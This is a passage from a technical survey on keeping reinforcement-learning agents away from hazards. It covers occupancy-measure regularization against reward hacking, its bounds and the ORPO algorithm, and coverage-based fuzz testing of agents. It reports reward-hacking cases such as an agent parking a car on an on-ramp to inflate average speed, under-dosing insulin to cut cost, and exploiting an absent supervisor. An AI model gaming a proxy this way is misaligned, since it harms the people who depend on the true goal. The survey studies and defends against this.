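2. The method invents trajectories for a user to judge. It looks for those with the highest or lowest predicted reward, those on which its predictions are least certain, and those least like the ones already judged.
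3. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
4. The finished agent plans ahead and takes the actions with the highest predicted reward.

In training, agents started in the corner opposite the trap. In the test, they started close to it and had to go round it to reach the goal. The comparison agents had received labels only for places they visited, and 75% of their test runs failed. The other agent learned from invented trajectories, which could begin anywhere, including inside the trap, so the user could label the trap unsafe and the agent learned to stay out.

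The user in this experiment was a program that knew the true rewards, whereas a person would make mistakes. The random exploration in step 1 can also enter hazards. According to the paper, one round of exploration can serve many later tasks, and safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace it. How far the method's invented trajectories should depart from its model depends on the task. In a car-racing game, the method did best when it kept to trajectories that were possible under the model, but in the trap task it had to be free to depart from the model.

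The designers of the closed-door agent could have used this method to show a user an invented step through the open door into H. The agent's training record would still contain no visits to H, and none to F with the door open, yet the agent might well take the long route if somebody opened the door. To find out whether it would, an engineer would have to look at the labels it learned from or open the door in a test.

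## Keeping a policy near trusted visits

Designers can build a shield or a penalty only for hazards they know about, and they often miss some because an agent can find ways of earning reward that nobody thought to forbid. But they may have a reference policy whose behaviour they trust, such as a controller already in use or a model of how people do the task. Occupancy-measure regularization compares the states the agent visits in training with those the reference policy visits, and lowers the agent's reward as the two diverge. This gives the agent a reason to avoid states the reference policy never visits, even if nobody has labelled them as hazards.

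*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed the method as a remedy for reward hacking. The agents in the paper train on a proxy reward, which stands in for a true reward that the designers cannot fully specify. Reward hacking occurs when an agent does better than the reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward. In one traffic simulation, for example, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. The agent permanently parked a car on the on-ramp, so the highway traffic kept up its speed while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived.

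### Similar actions, different states

Engineers more often penalize differences in action probabilities, but this can miss large differences in which states the policies visit. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a car on a coastal road beside a cliff. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.01% chance of swerving over the edge at each step, the trained policy has a 1% chance, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At every step on the road, the two policies' action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. But a car that goes over the cliff stays there, so the expected share of discounted time spent wrecked is about 1% under the reference policy and about 50% under the trained policy.

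The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actions, averaged over discounted time, is about 0.02, while the divergence between the occupancies is about 1.6. An engineer could multiply the action penalty by 100 to make up for this gap, but every harmless change, such as driving further from the edge, would then be penalized 100 times as much, and the agent could hardly improve on the reference policy.

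The same problem arises in a simulator where the agent doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the proxy measures only the cost of treatment, so the agent scores higher on the proxy by giving less insulin. Each dose can be close to the reference policy's dose while the patient's blood glucose drifts to levels that are rare under the reference policy.

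Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether occupancy divergence or action divergence is better at detecting reward hacking. They divided their training runs into segments and noted which ones showed hacking. In the glucose simulator, a randomly chosen hacking segment had a higher occupancy divergence than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time, compared with 79% for action divergence. Occupancy divergence was also the better detector in the other three environments, though in traffic the margin was only 100% to 98%.

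### Correlated proxies

A proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward is useless, so the theory needs some link between the two. In *Correlated Proxies*, the revised version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues define the link as a correlation over the reference policy's visits. A proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if

r = E[ (R̃ − J̃₀)/σ̃ × (R − J₀)/σ ] and r is above zero.

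E averages over state-action pairs, weighted by the reference policy's occupancy. J̃₀ and J₀ are the reference policy's average proxy and true rewards, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of those rewards under the same weighting. A reward model that fits the reference policy's data well meets this definition. If its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε.

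The correlation does not constrain the true reward in states the reference policy never visits. In the running example with the door open, suppose the true reward is 1 for each step at G and −5 for the step in H, and the proxy omits the −5. If the reference policy always takes the long route, the two rewards agree in every state it visits, so r is 1. But switching to the short route raises the proxy return from 0.6561 to 0.81 and cuts the true return to 0.36. The correlation would still be 1 even if the reward in H were −5,000.

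### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy also visits,

(J(π) − J₀)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J̃(π) − J̃₀)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

The left-hand side is the policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, which engineers can measure. The second is a penalty that depends on the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures,

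χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a), summed over all pairs,

where μ₀ is the reference policy's occupancy measure. The worse the proxy, the more the divergence counts. If the brackets come out positive, the policy has a higher true return than the reference policy.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy. Call the results Z̃ and Z.
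2. Treat Z̃ − rZ as the proxy's error. Under the reference policy its average is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r².
3. Under the new policy, the average error is the sum of (μ − μ₀) times the error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to √(1 − r²) × √χ².
4. The proxy gain is therefore at most r times the true gain plus this amount. Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose the reference policy takes the short route on 1% of runs, which makes the correlation about 0.95. Both rewards here depend only on the state, so the theorem lets us measure the divergence over states alone. A policy that always takes the short route gains 0.32 standard deviations on the proxy, but χ² is about 9.1 and the penalty is 0.90. The true return falls by 0.58 standard deviations, within the bound of 0.60. An agent that maximizes the penalized proxy would not switch to the short route, since 0.32 −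 0.90 is negative.

The best policy under the penalized objective is the reference policy itself, which passes through H in 1% of runs. Eliminating those visits would raise the true return slightly, but it would lower the proxy return and add a small penalty.

Despite the factor 1/r, the largest improvement the bound can guarantee shrinks as the proxy gets worse. A second result shows that the right-hand side can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is about 0.27√χ² at r = 0.5 and 0.05√χ² at r = 0.1. The bound can also underestimate the improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both rewards without visiting anything new, yet the bound is never above zero.

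Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound. They work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation and train the agent against that. With the proxy gain written as g, the guaranteed gain in true reward becomes

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the numerical case above, this limits the fall to 0.586 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 0.582.

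Both bounds depend on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### Chi-squared and KL at rare states

The penalty can use KL divergence instead of chi-squared, as the original 2024 paper did. The two treat rare states very differently. In the table, the hazard's occupancy changes from the reference policy's value to the agent's, and the agent divides the rest of its time among the other states in the same proportions as the reference policy.

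| Hazard occupancy, reference → agent | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.0001 → 0.09 | about 81 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 → 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 → any positive value | infinite | infinite |

In the first two rows, the agent spends the same 9% of its time in the hazard. When the reference policy's visits are 100 times rarer, chi-squared rises about 125-fold because it divides by the reference occupancy, while KL rises about fourfold because it uses only the logarithm of the ratio. The penalty in the bound is the square root of chi-squared, which still rises about 11-fold, from 0.8 to 9. Chi-squared therefore more strongly deters the agent from states that the reference policy almost never enters.

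In the third row, the agent stops visiting a hazard that the reference policy sometimes enters. Designers would welcome this change, but it still incurs a small penalty.

### The ORPO algorithm

In all but tiny environments, nobody can list the occupancy of every state. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, estimates the ratio μ/μ₀ with a second neural network, called a discriminator. Each round of training goes as follows:

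1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train the discriminator to give high scores to state-action pairs from the current policy and low scores to pairs from the reference policy. With perfect training, its score d(s, a) is the logarithm of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's data.
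4. Replace each reward R̃ with R̃ − (λ/√χ²) × (exp(d) − 1), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Update the policy on the new rewards with a standard method, proximal policy optimization, and start again.

If the agent visits a state ten times as often as the reference policy does, exp(d) − 1 is 9 and the agent loses reward there. If it visits half as often, the term is −0.5 and the agent receives a bonus. The algorithm therefore rewards the agent for returning to states it visits less often than the reference policy does, including hazards that the agent avoids but the reference policy sometimes enters.

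A state-action pair that the reference policy never visits has an infinite penalty in theory, but in practice the discriminator returns a finite score, and the code also caps the correction. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the cap, training broke down with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the true reward.

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO still visited some pairs that the reference policy never did. They attribute this to undertraining of the discriminator, which gets only a few updates per round, so its scores lag behind the policy's current behavior. When they trained it for longer, visits to such pairs dropped considerably. In the pandemic and glucose environments they detected no such pairs for any policy, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events. They identified the new pairs from the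 discriminator's output, so a failure to detect some pairs would affect both the penalty and the check on it.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic, glucose control, a pandemic simulator, a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and a chatbot. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an agent optimizing this proxy keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low. In the tomato grid, a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered to the robot.

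For traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues used a reference policy that imitated a standard model of human driving. The glucose policy imitated an existing insulin controller, and the pandemic policy imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments had used. The tomato robot's reference policy was trained on the true reward but took a random action 10% of the time.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with chi-squared penalties at the best strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

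| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −54.3 | −10.68 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −47.5 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

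Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its reference policy. Agents trained with the action penalty avoided this, but did no better than the reference policy in the glucose or pandemic environments. Agents trained with the penalty on state-action occupancy beat the reference policy in every environment. They closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward in the glucose environment, but less than half of it in the pandemic simulator.

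Traffic is the exception to the general pattern. The penalty on state occupancy alone did worse there than the action penalty (−2.18 against −1.29) and barely beat the reference policy. The traffic reward depends partly on how hard the cars accelerate, which may be why leaving out the actions did so much harm.

These results show each method at its best, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength λ using the true reward, which designers would not have. For the KL version, they also tried choosing λ from the divergences alone, by picking the value at which the divergence drops most sharply from the next smaller λ. This worked well in traffic when the penalty covered state-action occupancy. In glucose, the true reward was −158.7 with a penalty on state occupancy and −181.6 with one on state-action occupancy. Both are much better than the result with no penalty, but more than twice as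 bad as the reference policy's.

A strong penalty can also leave the agent worse off than the reference policy, although in theory a strong enough penalty returns the agent to that policy. In the glucose environment, with λ at five times its best value, the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy gave a median of −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6.

### Chatbots and multi-step agents

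Penalties on action probabilities are standard in training chatbots from human feedback, and there they work reasonably well. Laidlaw and colleagues explain why. In the usual set-up, a prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model writes one response, and a reward model scores it. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The policy has no influence on which prompts arrive, so their probability cancels:

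μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) = π(a|s)/π₀(a|s),

where π₀ is the reference policy. The two kinds of penalty are then identical, for KL and chi-squared alike.

For KL, the equality also holds if each token (a word or part of one) counts as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any text. The divergence between the occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the divergences between token choices.

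An agent that works over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer, can reach the same state in many ways. If the state records which files exist, two agents can reach the same state by deleting a database with different commands, even though their action probabilities differ a lot. Conversely, one rare command can put an agent in a state from which it never recovers, as with the car and the cliff.

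A KL penalty on occupancies differs from one on actions only if engineers define states that group transcripts by outcome, which requires some idea of which outcomes matter. If they define the state as the full transcript of commands and results, different histories never lead to the same state, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of occupancies and the two penalties agree.

The chatbot experiment compared only chi-squared and KL. The median true reward was almost the same, 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. An automatic judge preferred the chi-squared model's responses to the reference model's 52.8% of the time, and all five seeds fell between 52% and 54%. With KL the median was 51.5%, but one seed had hacked its reward and won only 11.9% of comparisons.

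### Whether any penalty strength works

The penalty must be strong enough to rule out hacking and weak enough to allow real improvement. In some environments, no single strength meets both conditions. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy return of 1. A good policy earns 2 at a divergence of 1, and a hacking policy earns 6 at a divergence of 3. With a penalty of λ times the divergence, the good policy beats the reference policy only if λ is below 1, and it beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 2. If the hacking policy had a divergence of 6, any λ between 0.8 and 1 would work.

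In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ran this check on four grid environments. For each of ten seeds, they trained three agents. The first learned in a version of the grid where hacking was impossible, and served as the reference policy. The second trained on the observed reward and learned to hack. The third trained on the true reward. They then tested whether any λ above zero would rank the third policy above the other two.

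The answer depends on how the agents turn their value estimates into actions. Softmax agents choose each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. ε-greedy agents take the action with the highest estimated value but act at random 5% of the time. The table gives the share of seeds for which a suitable λ exists.

| Environment | Softmax, either divergence | ε-greedy, √χ² | ε-greedy, KL |
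|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Absent Supervisor is the closest of the four to the running example. The shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment cell, where the agent loses observed reward only if a supervisor is present. In the safe version the supervisor is always present, so the reference policy learns to go around the cell. In the full version the supervisor is absent half the time, and a hacking agent cuts through the cell when that happens. A suitable λ exists more often here, probably because the reference policy already does roughly what the designers want and the good policy hardly has to depart from it. In Rocks and Diamonds, where the agent can flip a switch that makes worthless rocks give ten times as much reward as diamonds, no seed had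 a suitable λ.

Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies and did not train any agent with ORPO. If no λ ranks the good policy first, ORPO cannot be relied on to find it, but it might still find an intermediate policy that improves on the reference policy without hacking. Results also depend heavily on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues got large improvements in their own tomato grid, where the reference policy had trained on the true reward. In Opryshko and colleagues' version, the reference policy had trained in a grid without the object that causes the hacking.

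Their own method needs no reference policy. Before an agent learns from a surprising experience, the method forecasts how the agent would behave with and without learning from it, and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to worse behaviour by the agent's current estimates. The method needs some early data free of hacking, and it slowed training by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2 on the simulated robot tasks. In all seven test environments, it did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

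### Moving away from a bad example

Designers who lack a trusted policy may still have an example of one the agent should avoid. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (Venuto, Boussioux et al., 2019) reverses the sign of the penalty, so the agent earns its task reward plus a bonus proportional to the KL divergence between its own state occupancy and that of a dangerous demonstrator. The agent only needs to see which states the demonstrator visits, so video of bad driving could in principle be enough, without a record of the driver's control inputs.

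They tested this in grids containing lava, which ended the episode with no reward. The demonstrators had learned to walk into the lava, and grids with several lava cells had one demonstrator for each cell. In maps of where the agents spent their time, the agent with the bonus kept one cell further from the lava than the agent without it. In all six grids, at least one version of the method reached 85% success with less training than the same algorithm without the bonus. The reduction ranged from about 4% to 69%.

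Staying one cell further away is direct evidence about visits to a hazard, and the ORPO experiments do not provide such evidence. But under the bonus, visiting the harmless cells on the demonstrator's path to the lava counts against the agent as much as visiting the lava. Venuto and colleagues note that some agents had to follow the demonstrator for a while before turning towards the goal, and that the method worked best when the lava was in a separate area, such as a room with one entrance.

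The exact form of the bonus has a further weakness, because KL divergence is infinite if the agent spends any time in a state the demonstrator never visits. Suppose the demonstrator in the running example always takes the short route. An agent that takes the long route on 1% of runs then earns the same infinite bonus as one that always takes it, even though the first agent still walks through H on 99% of runs. Estimates from data are finite, so real agents don't face quite this incentive, but the size of their bonus depends on how the estimator treats states with no data.

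Laidlaw and colleagues also used the KL version of ORPO to push agents away from a policy that had hacked its reward. The agents earned much more true reward than the hacking policy in all four environments. In traffic, they even beat the best result from pulling the agent towards a trusted policy, but in the glucose and pandemic environments they earned less than the trusted policy itself. Pushing apart action probabilities instead of occupancies failed in the tomato grid and in traffic, but worked better in the glucose and pandemic environments.

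### What a small divergence implies about a hazard

A small divergence does limit how much time an agent can spend in a hazard. If the reference policy's occupancy there is p and the chi-squared divergence is at most c, the agent's occupancy is at most

p + √(c p (1 − p)).

With c = 1, the limit is about 11% for p = 0.01 and about 1% for p = 0.0001. If p is zero, the limit is also zero. The limit holds only in the environment where both policies ran, and only if the divergence estimate is sound. That estimate is least certain for the rare states that matter most. Both occupancies are also discounted, so visits late in a run count for little.

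The limit applies to every state, whether or not it is dangerous. Suppose a third route from F to G runs through a harmless corridor that the reference policy has never used. Entering the corridor carries the same penalty as entering H. A regularized agent that stays out of both has learned to keep to states the reference policy visits. An engineer who looks only at H would see zero visits, just as with an agent that had learned to avoid H in particular. The difference would appear if the designers later added the corridor to the reference policy's routes, since that would leave the penalty on H unchanged.

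A small divergence is even weaker evidence when the door is closed. The penalized, closed-door and shielded agents have identical occupancies in their closed-door logs, so the divergence between any two of them is zero. If any one of them were the reference policy for the others, the divergence penalty would never apply.

It is also uncertain which habits remain once the penalty is removed. As with the closed-door agent, further training with the door open and no penalty would gradually remove any habit of taking the long route. If training stops, the agent keeps whatever habits it has. An agent that tried the short route early and lost reward for it may well keep taking the long route, and would then meet the definition of an internalized constraint. But in the traffic, glucose and pandemic experiments, training began from a copy of the reference policy. An agent that starts this way may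 never stray far enough to incur a large penalty, and so may learn nothing from the penalty.

These points about removing the penalty follow from the objective and the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues measured true reward in the environments where they trained the agents, and did not continue training them without the penalty. An engineer with access to the training record could at least count how often the agent entered states with a large correction, and check whether it entered them less often afterwards.

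## Audits that measure how much of the state space was tested

A coverage audit measures which situations the tests reached, including those the agent would never have reached on its own, whereas a visitation distribution shows where the agent chose to go. Testers can start a run anywhere the simulator allows, so they can place an agent in front of a hazard that it rarely approaches in ordinary use. If the tests reached nearly every situation and found no failures, a hidden failure seems unlikely. How unlikely depends on what the testers counted and on whether wider testing finds more failures.

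### Ways to count coverage

Many state variables, such as speed, are continuous, so testers first divide their ranges into bins. Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *DiCriTest*, a method for generating test scenarios, do this with equal bins. For a variable that runs from a to b, the edges of m bins are at

a + (j/m)(b − a), for j = 0, 1, …, m.

A cell is one choice of bin for every variable. With d variables and K bins each, there are Kᵈ cells, and full coverage is the share of them that the tests reached. Kᵈ soon becomes unmanageable, so testers also use criteria with fewer items to count:

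- K-multisection coverage takes the variables one at a time. If the tests reached nᵢ of the K bins of variable i, the coverage is (1/d) Σ nᵢ/K.
- Pairwise coverage takes them two at a time. It is the number of combinations of two bins, from two different variables, that the tests reached, divided by K²d(d − 1)/2.
- State boundary coverage concerns extremes. If the tests went above the highest training value of U variables and below the lowest training value of L variables, the coverage is (U + L)/2d.

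State-action coverage is the number of distinct cell-action pairs in the tests divided by A × Kᵈ, where A is the number of actions and Kᵈ is the number of cells in the full grid.

With six variables, ten bins each and four actions, the criteria differ enormously in what they demand.

| Criterion | Items to cover | Fewest steps that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| State boundary | 12 | 2 |
| K-multisection | 60 | 10 |
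| Pairwise | 1,500 | at least 100 |
| Full cells | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| State-action | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

### What the cheaper criteria miss

Suppose the six variables are a warehouse robot's speed, load and battery charge, the slope and grip of the floor, and the distance to a stairwell. The robot can fall down the stairs only if its speed is in the top bin while grip and distance are both in the bottom bin. Of the million cells, 1,000 meet all three conditions.

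A test suite could reach all of the other 999,000 cells and still contain no exposures, because the robot would never be in a position to fall. Its K-multisection and pairwise coverage would both be 100%, since each pair of the three conditions occurs somewhere without the third, and its full coverage would be 99.9%.

A realistic suite is much smaller. A thousand states drawn evenly at random have about a 94% chance of covering all 1,500 pairwise items, and about a 37% chance of including no state that combines the three conditions. They cover at most 0.1% of the full cells.

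In the running example, K-multisection coverage can be misleading after only two runs. One starts at F with the door closed and the other at B1 with the door open. Together they cover both door positions and every location except H, but they never cover F with the door open. Pairwise coverage of location and door would reveal this gap.

State-action coverage has a different problem because testers choose where a run starts, but the agent chooses its actions. If the pair "F with the door open, step towards H" is missing, either nobody opened the door or the agent could have stepped towards H and didn't. An agent that reliably avoids H can never reach 100% coverage, so a tester who treats every gap as a fault in the test suite would be trying to make the agent fail.

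### MDPFuzz and its replication

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is a way of finding software bugs by generating large numbers of inputs automatically. Fuzzers for ordinary programs often use code coverage as a guide, keeping an input for further changes if it ran a part of the program that earlier inputs had not. *MDPFuzz* (2021) adapted this to agents, with states in place of lines of code. It treats the agent as a black box and changes only the starting state:

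1. Draw random starting states, called seeds. Run the agent from each and record the states it passes through and its total reward.
2. Give each seed an "energy", which is higher if a small change to the start makes a large difference to the reward.
3. Pick a seed, favouring those with high energy, and change it slightly. The new start must still be realistic and the task still solvable.
4. Run the agent from the new start. If it crashes, save the case as a failure.
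5. If it doesn't crash, keep the new start as a seed if the reward fell or if the run's states were unlike those of earlier runs. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop after 12 hours.

In step 5, the fuzzer measures coverage by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of several bell curves, to the states observed so far. A run with low probability under this model counts as new.

The original evaluation of MDPFuzz found that guiding the fuzzer with a coverage model helped. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the comparison with and without the model, added random testing as a baseline and varied the model's settings. In most cases the fuzzer found more failures without the coverage model, when it only favoured sensitive starting states and falling rewards.

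### Curiosity-driven testing

A poor result for one measure of novelty doesn't rule out a better one. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, replaced the mixture model with two small neural networks in a fuzzer called CureFuzz. One network, T, has random weights that never change. The other, P, learns to imitate T's output on every state the tests reach. The novelty of a state s is the remaining error,

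‖T(s) − P(s)‖².

The error is small for tested states and states close to them, because similar inputs give similar outputs, and it is larger in untested regions of the state space.

CureFuzz spends up to two hours drawing random seeds. It then gives each one an energy of

exp(−αR) + exp(βn) + γv,

where R is the total reward, n is the average novelty of the states in the run, and v is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The constants α, β and γ set the weights. A seed's chance of selection is proportional to its energy. To mutate a seed in the driving simulator CARLA, for example, the fuzzer slightly shifts the positions and angles of all the cars, and throws out illegal arrangements and any that begin with a collision. If the agent crashes, CureFuzz saves the case. If not, it keeps the mutated start when the novelty is above a threshold or the reward is lower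 than the parent's.

He, Yang and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which generates test cases with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network best known for producing images. They ran all three for 12 hours on five agents. CureFuzz had the highest or joint-highest coverage on all five and found the most crashes on four. For an agent that drives in CARLA, it found 295 crashes, against 158 for G-Model and 120 for MDPFuzz. These totals don't isolate the effect of novelty, though, because CureFuzz also favours low rewards and sensitive starts.

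The exception was a game in which three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. G-Model had the lowest coverage there, but it found 185 crashes, compared with CureFuzz's 85, and its crashes fell into more cells. It had concentrated on positions near the edge of the permitted area. Without CureFuzz, the link between coverage and crashes looks weak. For four of the five agents, whichever of MDPFuzz and G-Model had more coverage on the coarsest grid found fewer crashes.

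The percentages depend heavily on the grid. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, CureFuzz covered 11% of the cells with five bins per variable and 1.2% with ten. A coverage figure means little unless the tester also reports the variables and the bins.

### Five fuzzers and random testing

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks, repeating each run five times. In MountainCar a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, in BipedalWalker a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and in CARLA a car drives through a city. The agents were fairly robust, failing on 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests. The table gives the average number of different crashes.

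| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

The MDPFuzz at the top is an updated version, which Kang and colleagues chose because the replication had found that simpler rules often beat the original coverage guide. SeqDivFuzz, which relies most on state coverage, stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs. It found the fewest crashes on two of the three tasks. Random testing beat most of the purpose-built tools on the two simpler tasks.

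Part of the difference is speed. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz completed about 7,400 tests and random testing about 445,000. The crash rates were much closer, at 1.3% of SeqDivFuzz's tests and 1.8% of the random ones. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard seeds so readily that they ran out of seeds before the 12 hours were up. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, the same as its number of starting seeds, so its rule for discarding seeds probably set the limit.

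On BipedalWalker, wider exploration found crashes from more varied starting conditions, but the robot fell over in much the same way. Kang and colleagues clustered the crashes by starting conditions and, separately, by what the agent did. SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from 8 clusters of starting conditions, compared with 2 for every other method, but formed only 2 clusters of behaviour, compared with about 16 for random testing. In CARLA, SeqDivFuzz did well on both measures. The updated MDPFuzz found almost twice as many crashes there as random testing, but they formed 2 clusters of behaviour, compared with 6 for random testing.

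Varied failures were also more useful for repairs. After Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on SeqDivFuzz's crashes, all six testing methods found fewer crashes, with reductions of 2% to 80%. Retraining on any other tool's crashes did not reduce the number for all six methods. After retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, for instance, random testing found 48% more.

### Failure-based testing

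Testers often have some idea of where an agent will struggle. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) combines such guesses with an even spread of tests. Its method, PRT, builds each new test by finding the variable with the widest gap between the values already tested and usually picking a value near the middle of the gap. It then repeats the process for the next variable, using only earlier tests close to the chosen value. Gaps at the edge of a range count double, so the method begins with extreme values, which are often the hardest. Testers who expect trouble elsewhere can direct the early tests there instead. PRT needs no information about the agent's states, actions or rewards.

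Lin and colleagues tested four agents that each failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. They counted how many tests each method needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 attempts, instead of setting a time limit.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
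| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QDFuzz | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT's tests were also the most evenly spread on every task, but that can't be the main reason it was faster, because random tests were the next most even in most cases and took two to eight times as long. The main reason was probably the testers' advance guess about the hard cases. In Mountain Car, where they had guessed the middle of the range and the failures lay to one side, MDPFuzz needed far fewer tests because low rewards guided it to the failures. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so reward can't guide a fuzzer's search. On Humanoid, a simulated robot whose starting pose has 47 variables, PRT's lead over CureFuzz and QDFuzz could have been due to chance.

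Covering the state space evenly matters more for failures that nobody expects. Lin and colleagues found that most failures formed blocks around the difficult cases, but some were isolated points elsewhere. Methods that concentrate on promising regions can miss these isolated points. QDFuzz always missed one group of failures in Cart Pole, and G-Model found a failure in Mountain Car in only one of its 20 attempts.

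Measuring coverage can also take more time than it is worth. On Humanoid, MDPFuzz's mixture model took about 553 seconds to analyse a single test. Preparing the usual 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so Lin and colleagues switched the model off.

### Testing an agent against its own logs

All of these methods look for crashes. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also looks for runs in which the agent could have earned more reward. Its tool, Delta, first runs CureFuzz for two hours and records everything the agent does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on those records alone. For another two hours, it starts both agents from the same states and reports a bug whenever the challenger earns a higher total reward. The search favours starting states that lead to new states, that give the challenger a large lead, or from which the two agents take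 different paths.

He, Shi and colleagues ran Delta five times on each of five simulated control tasks. They compared it with MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and the diffusion method, giving every tool the same challenger and two-hour limit. In the table, the figure in brackets is the number of grid cells that contained at least one bug, and the last column gives the best result from any other tool for each count.

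| Task | Delta | Delta without the novelty term | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 106 (81) | 94 (39) | 72 (47) |
| MountainCar | 3,752 (58) | 2,373 (44) | 1,959 (49) |
| Acrobot | 5,450 (467) | 2,963 (343) | 3,869 (93) |
| Hopper | 1,739 (1,649) | 1,465 (1,329) | 1,261 (769) |
| Walker2D | 1,543 (1,508) | 1,252 (1,236) | 1,150 (830) |

This comparison is better evidence than the crash totals for whole tools that seeking out new states helps find bugs, because the version of Delta in the middle column lacks only that part of the search. That version found fewer bugs, in fewer cells, on every task. The margins of error overlap for Hopper and Walker2D, so the evidence comes mainly from the first three rows.

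However, a bug in this sense is different from an entry into a hazard. In the running example with the door open, suppose the agent takes the long route and the challenger takes the short one through H. If the reward carries no penalty for H, the challenger earns more reward, and Delta would report the agent's avoidance as a bug. That report would be useful to an engineer studying avoidance because it shows that the agent stayed out of H when entering would have earned more reward. But the challenger learns only from the agent's records. If the agent has never gone through H, the challenger has no examples of the short route to learn from and may never take it.

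### Neuron coverage and language models

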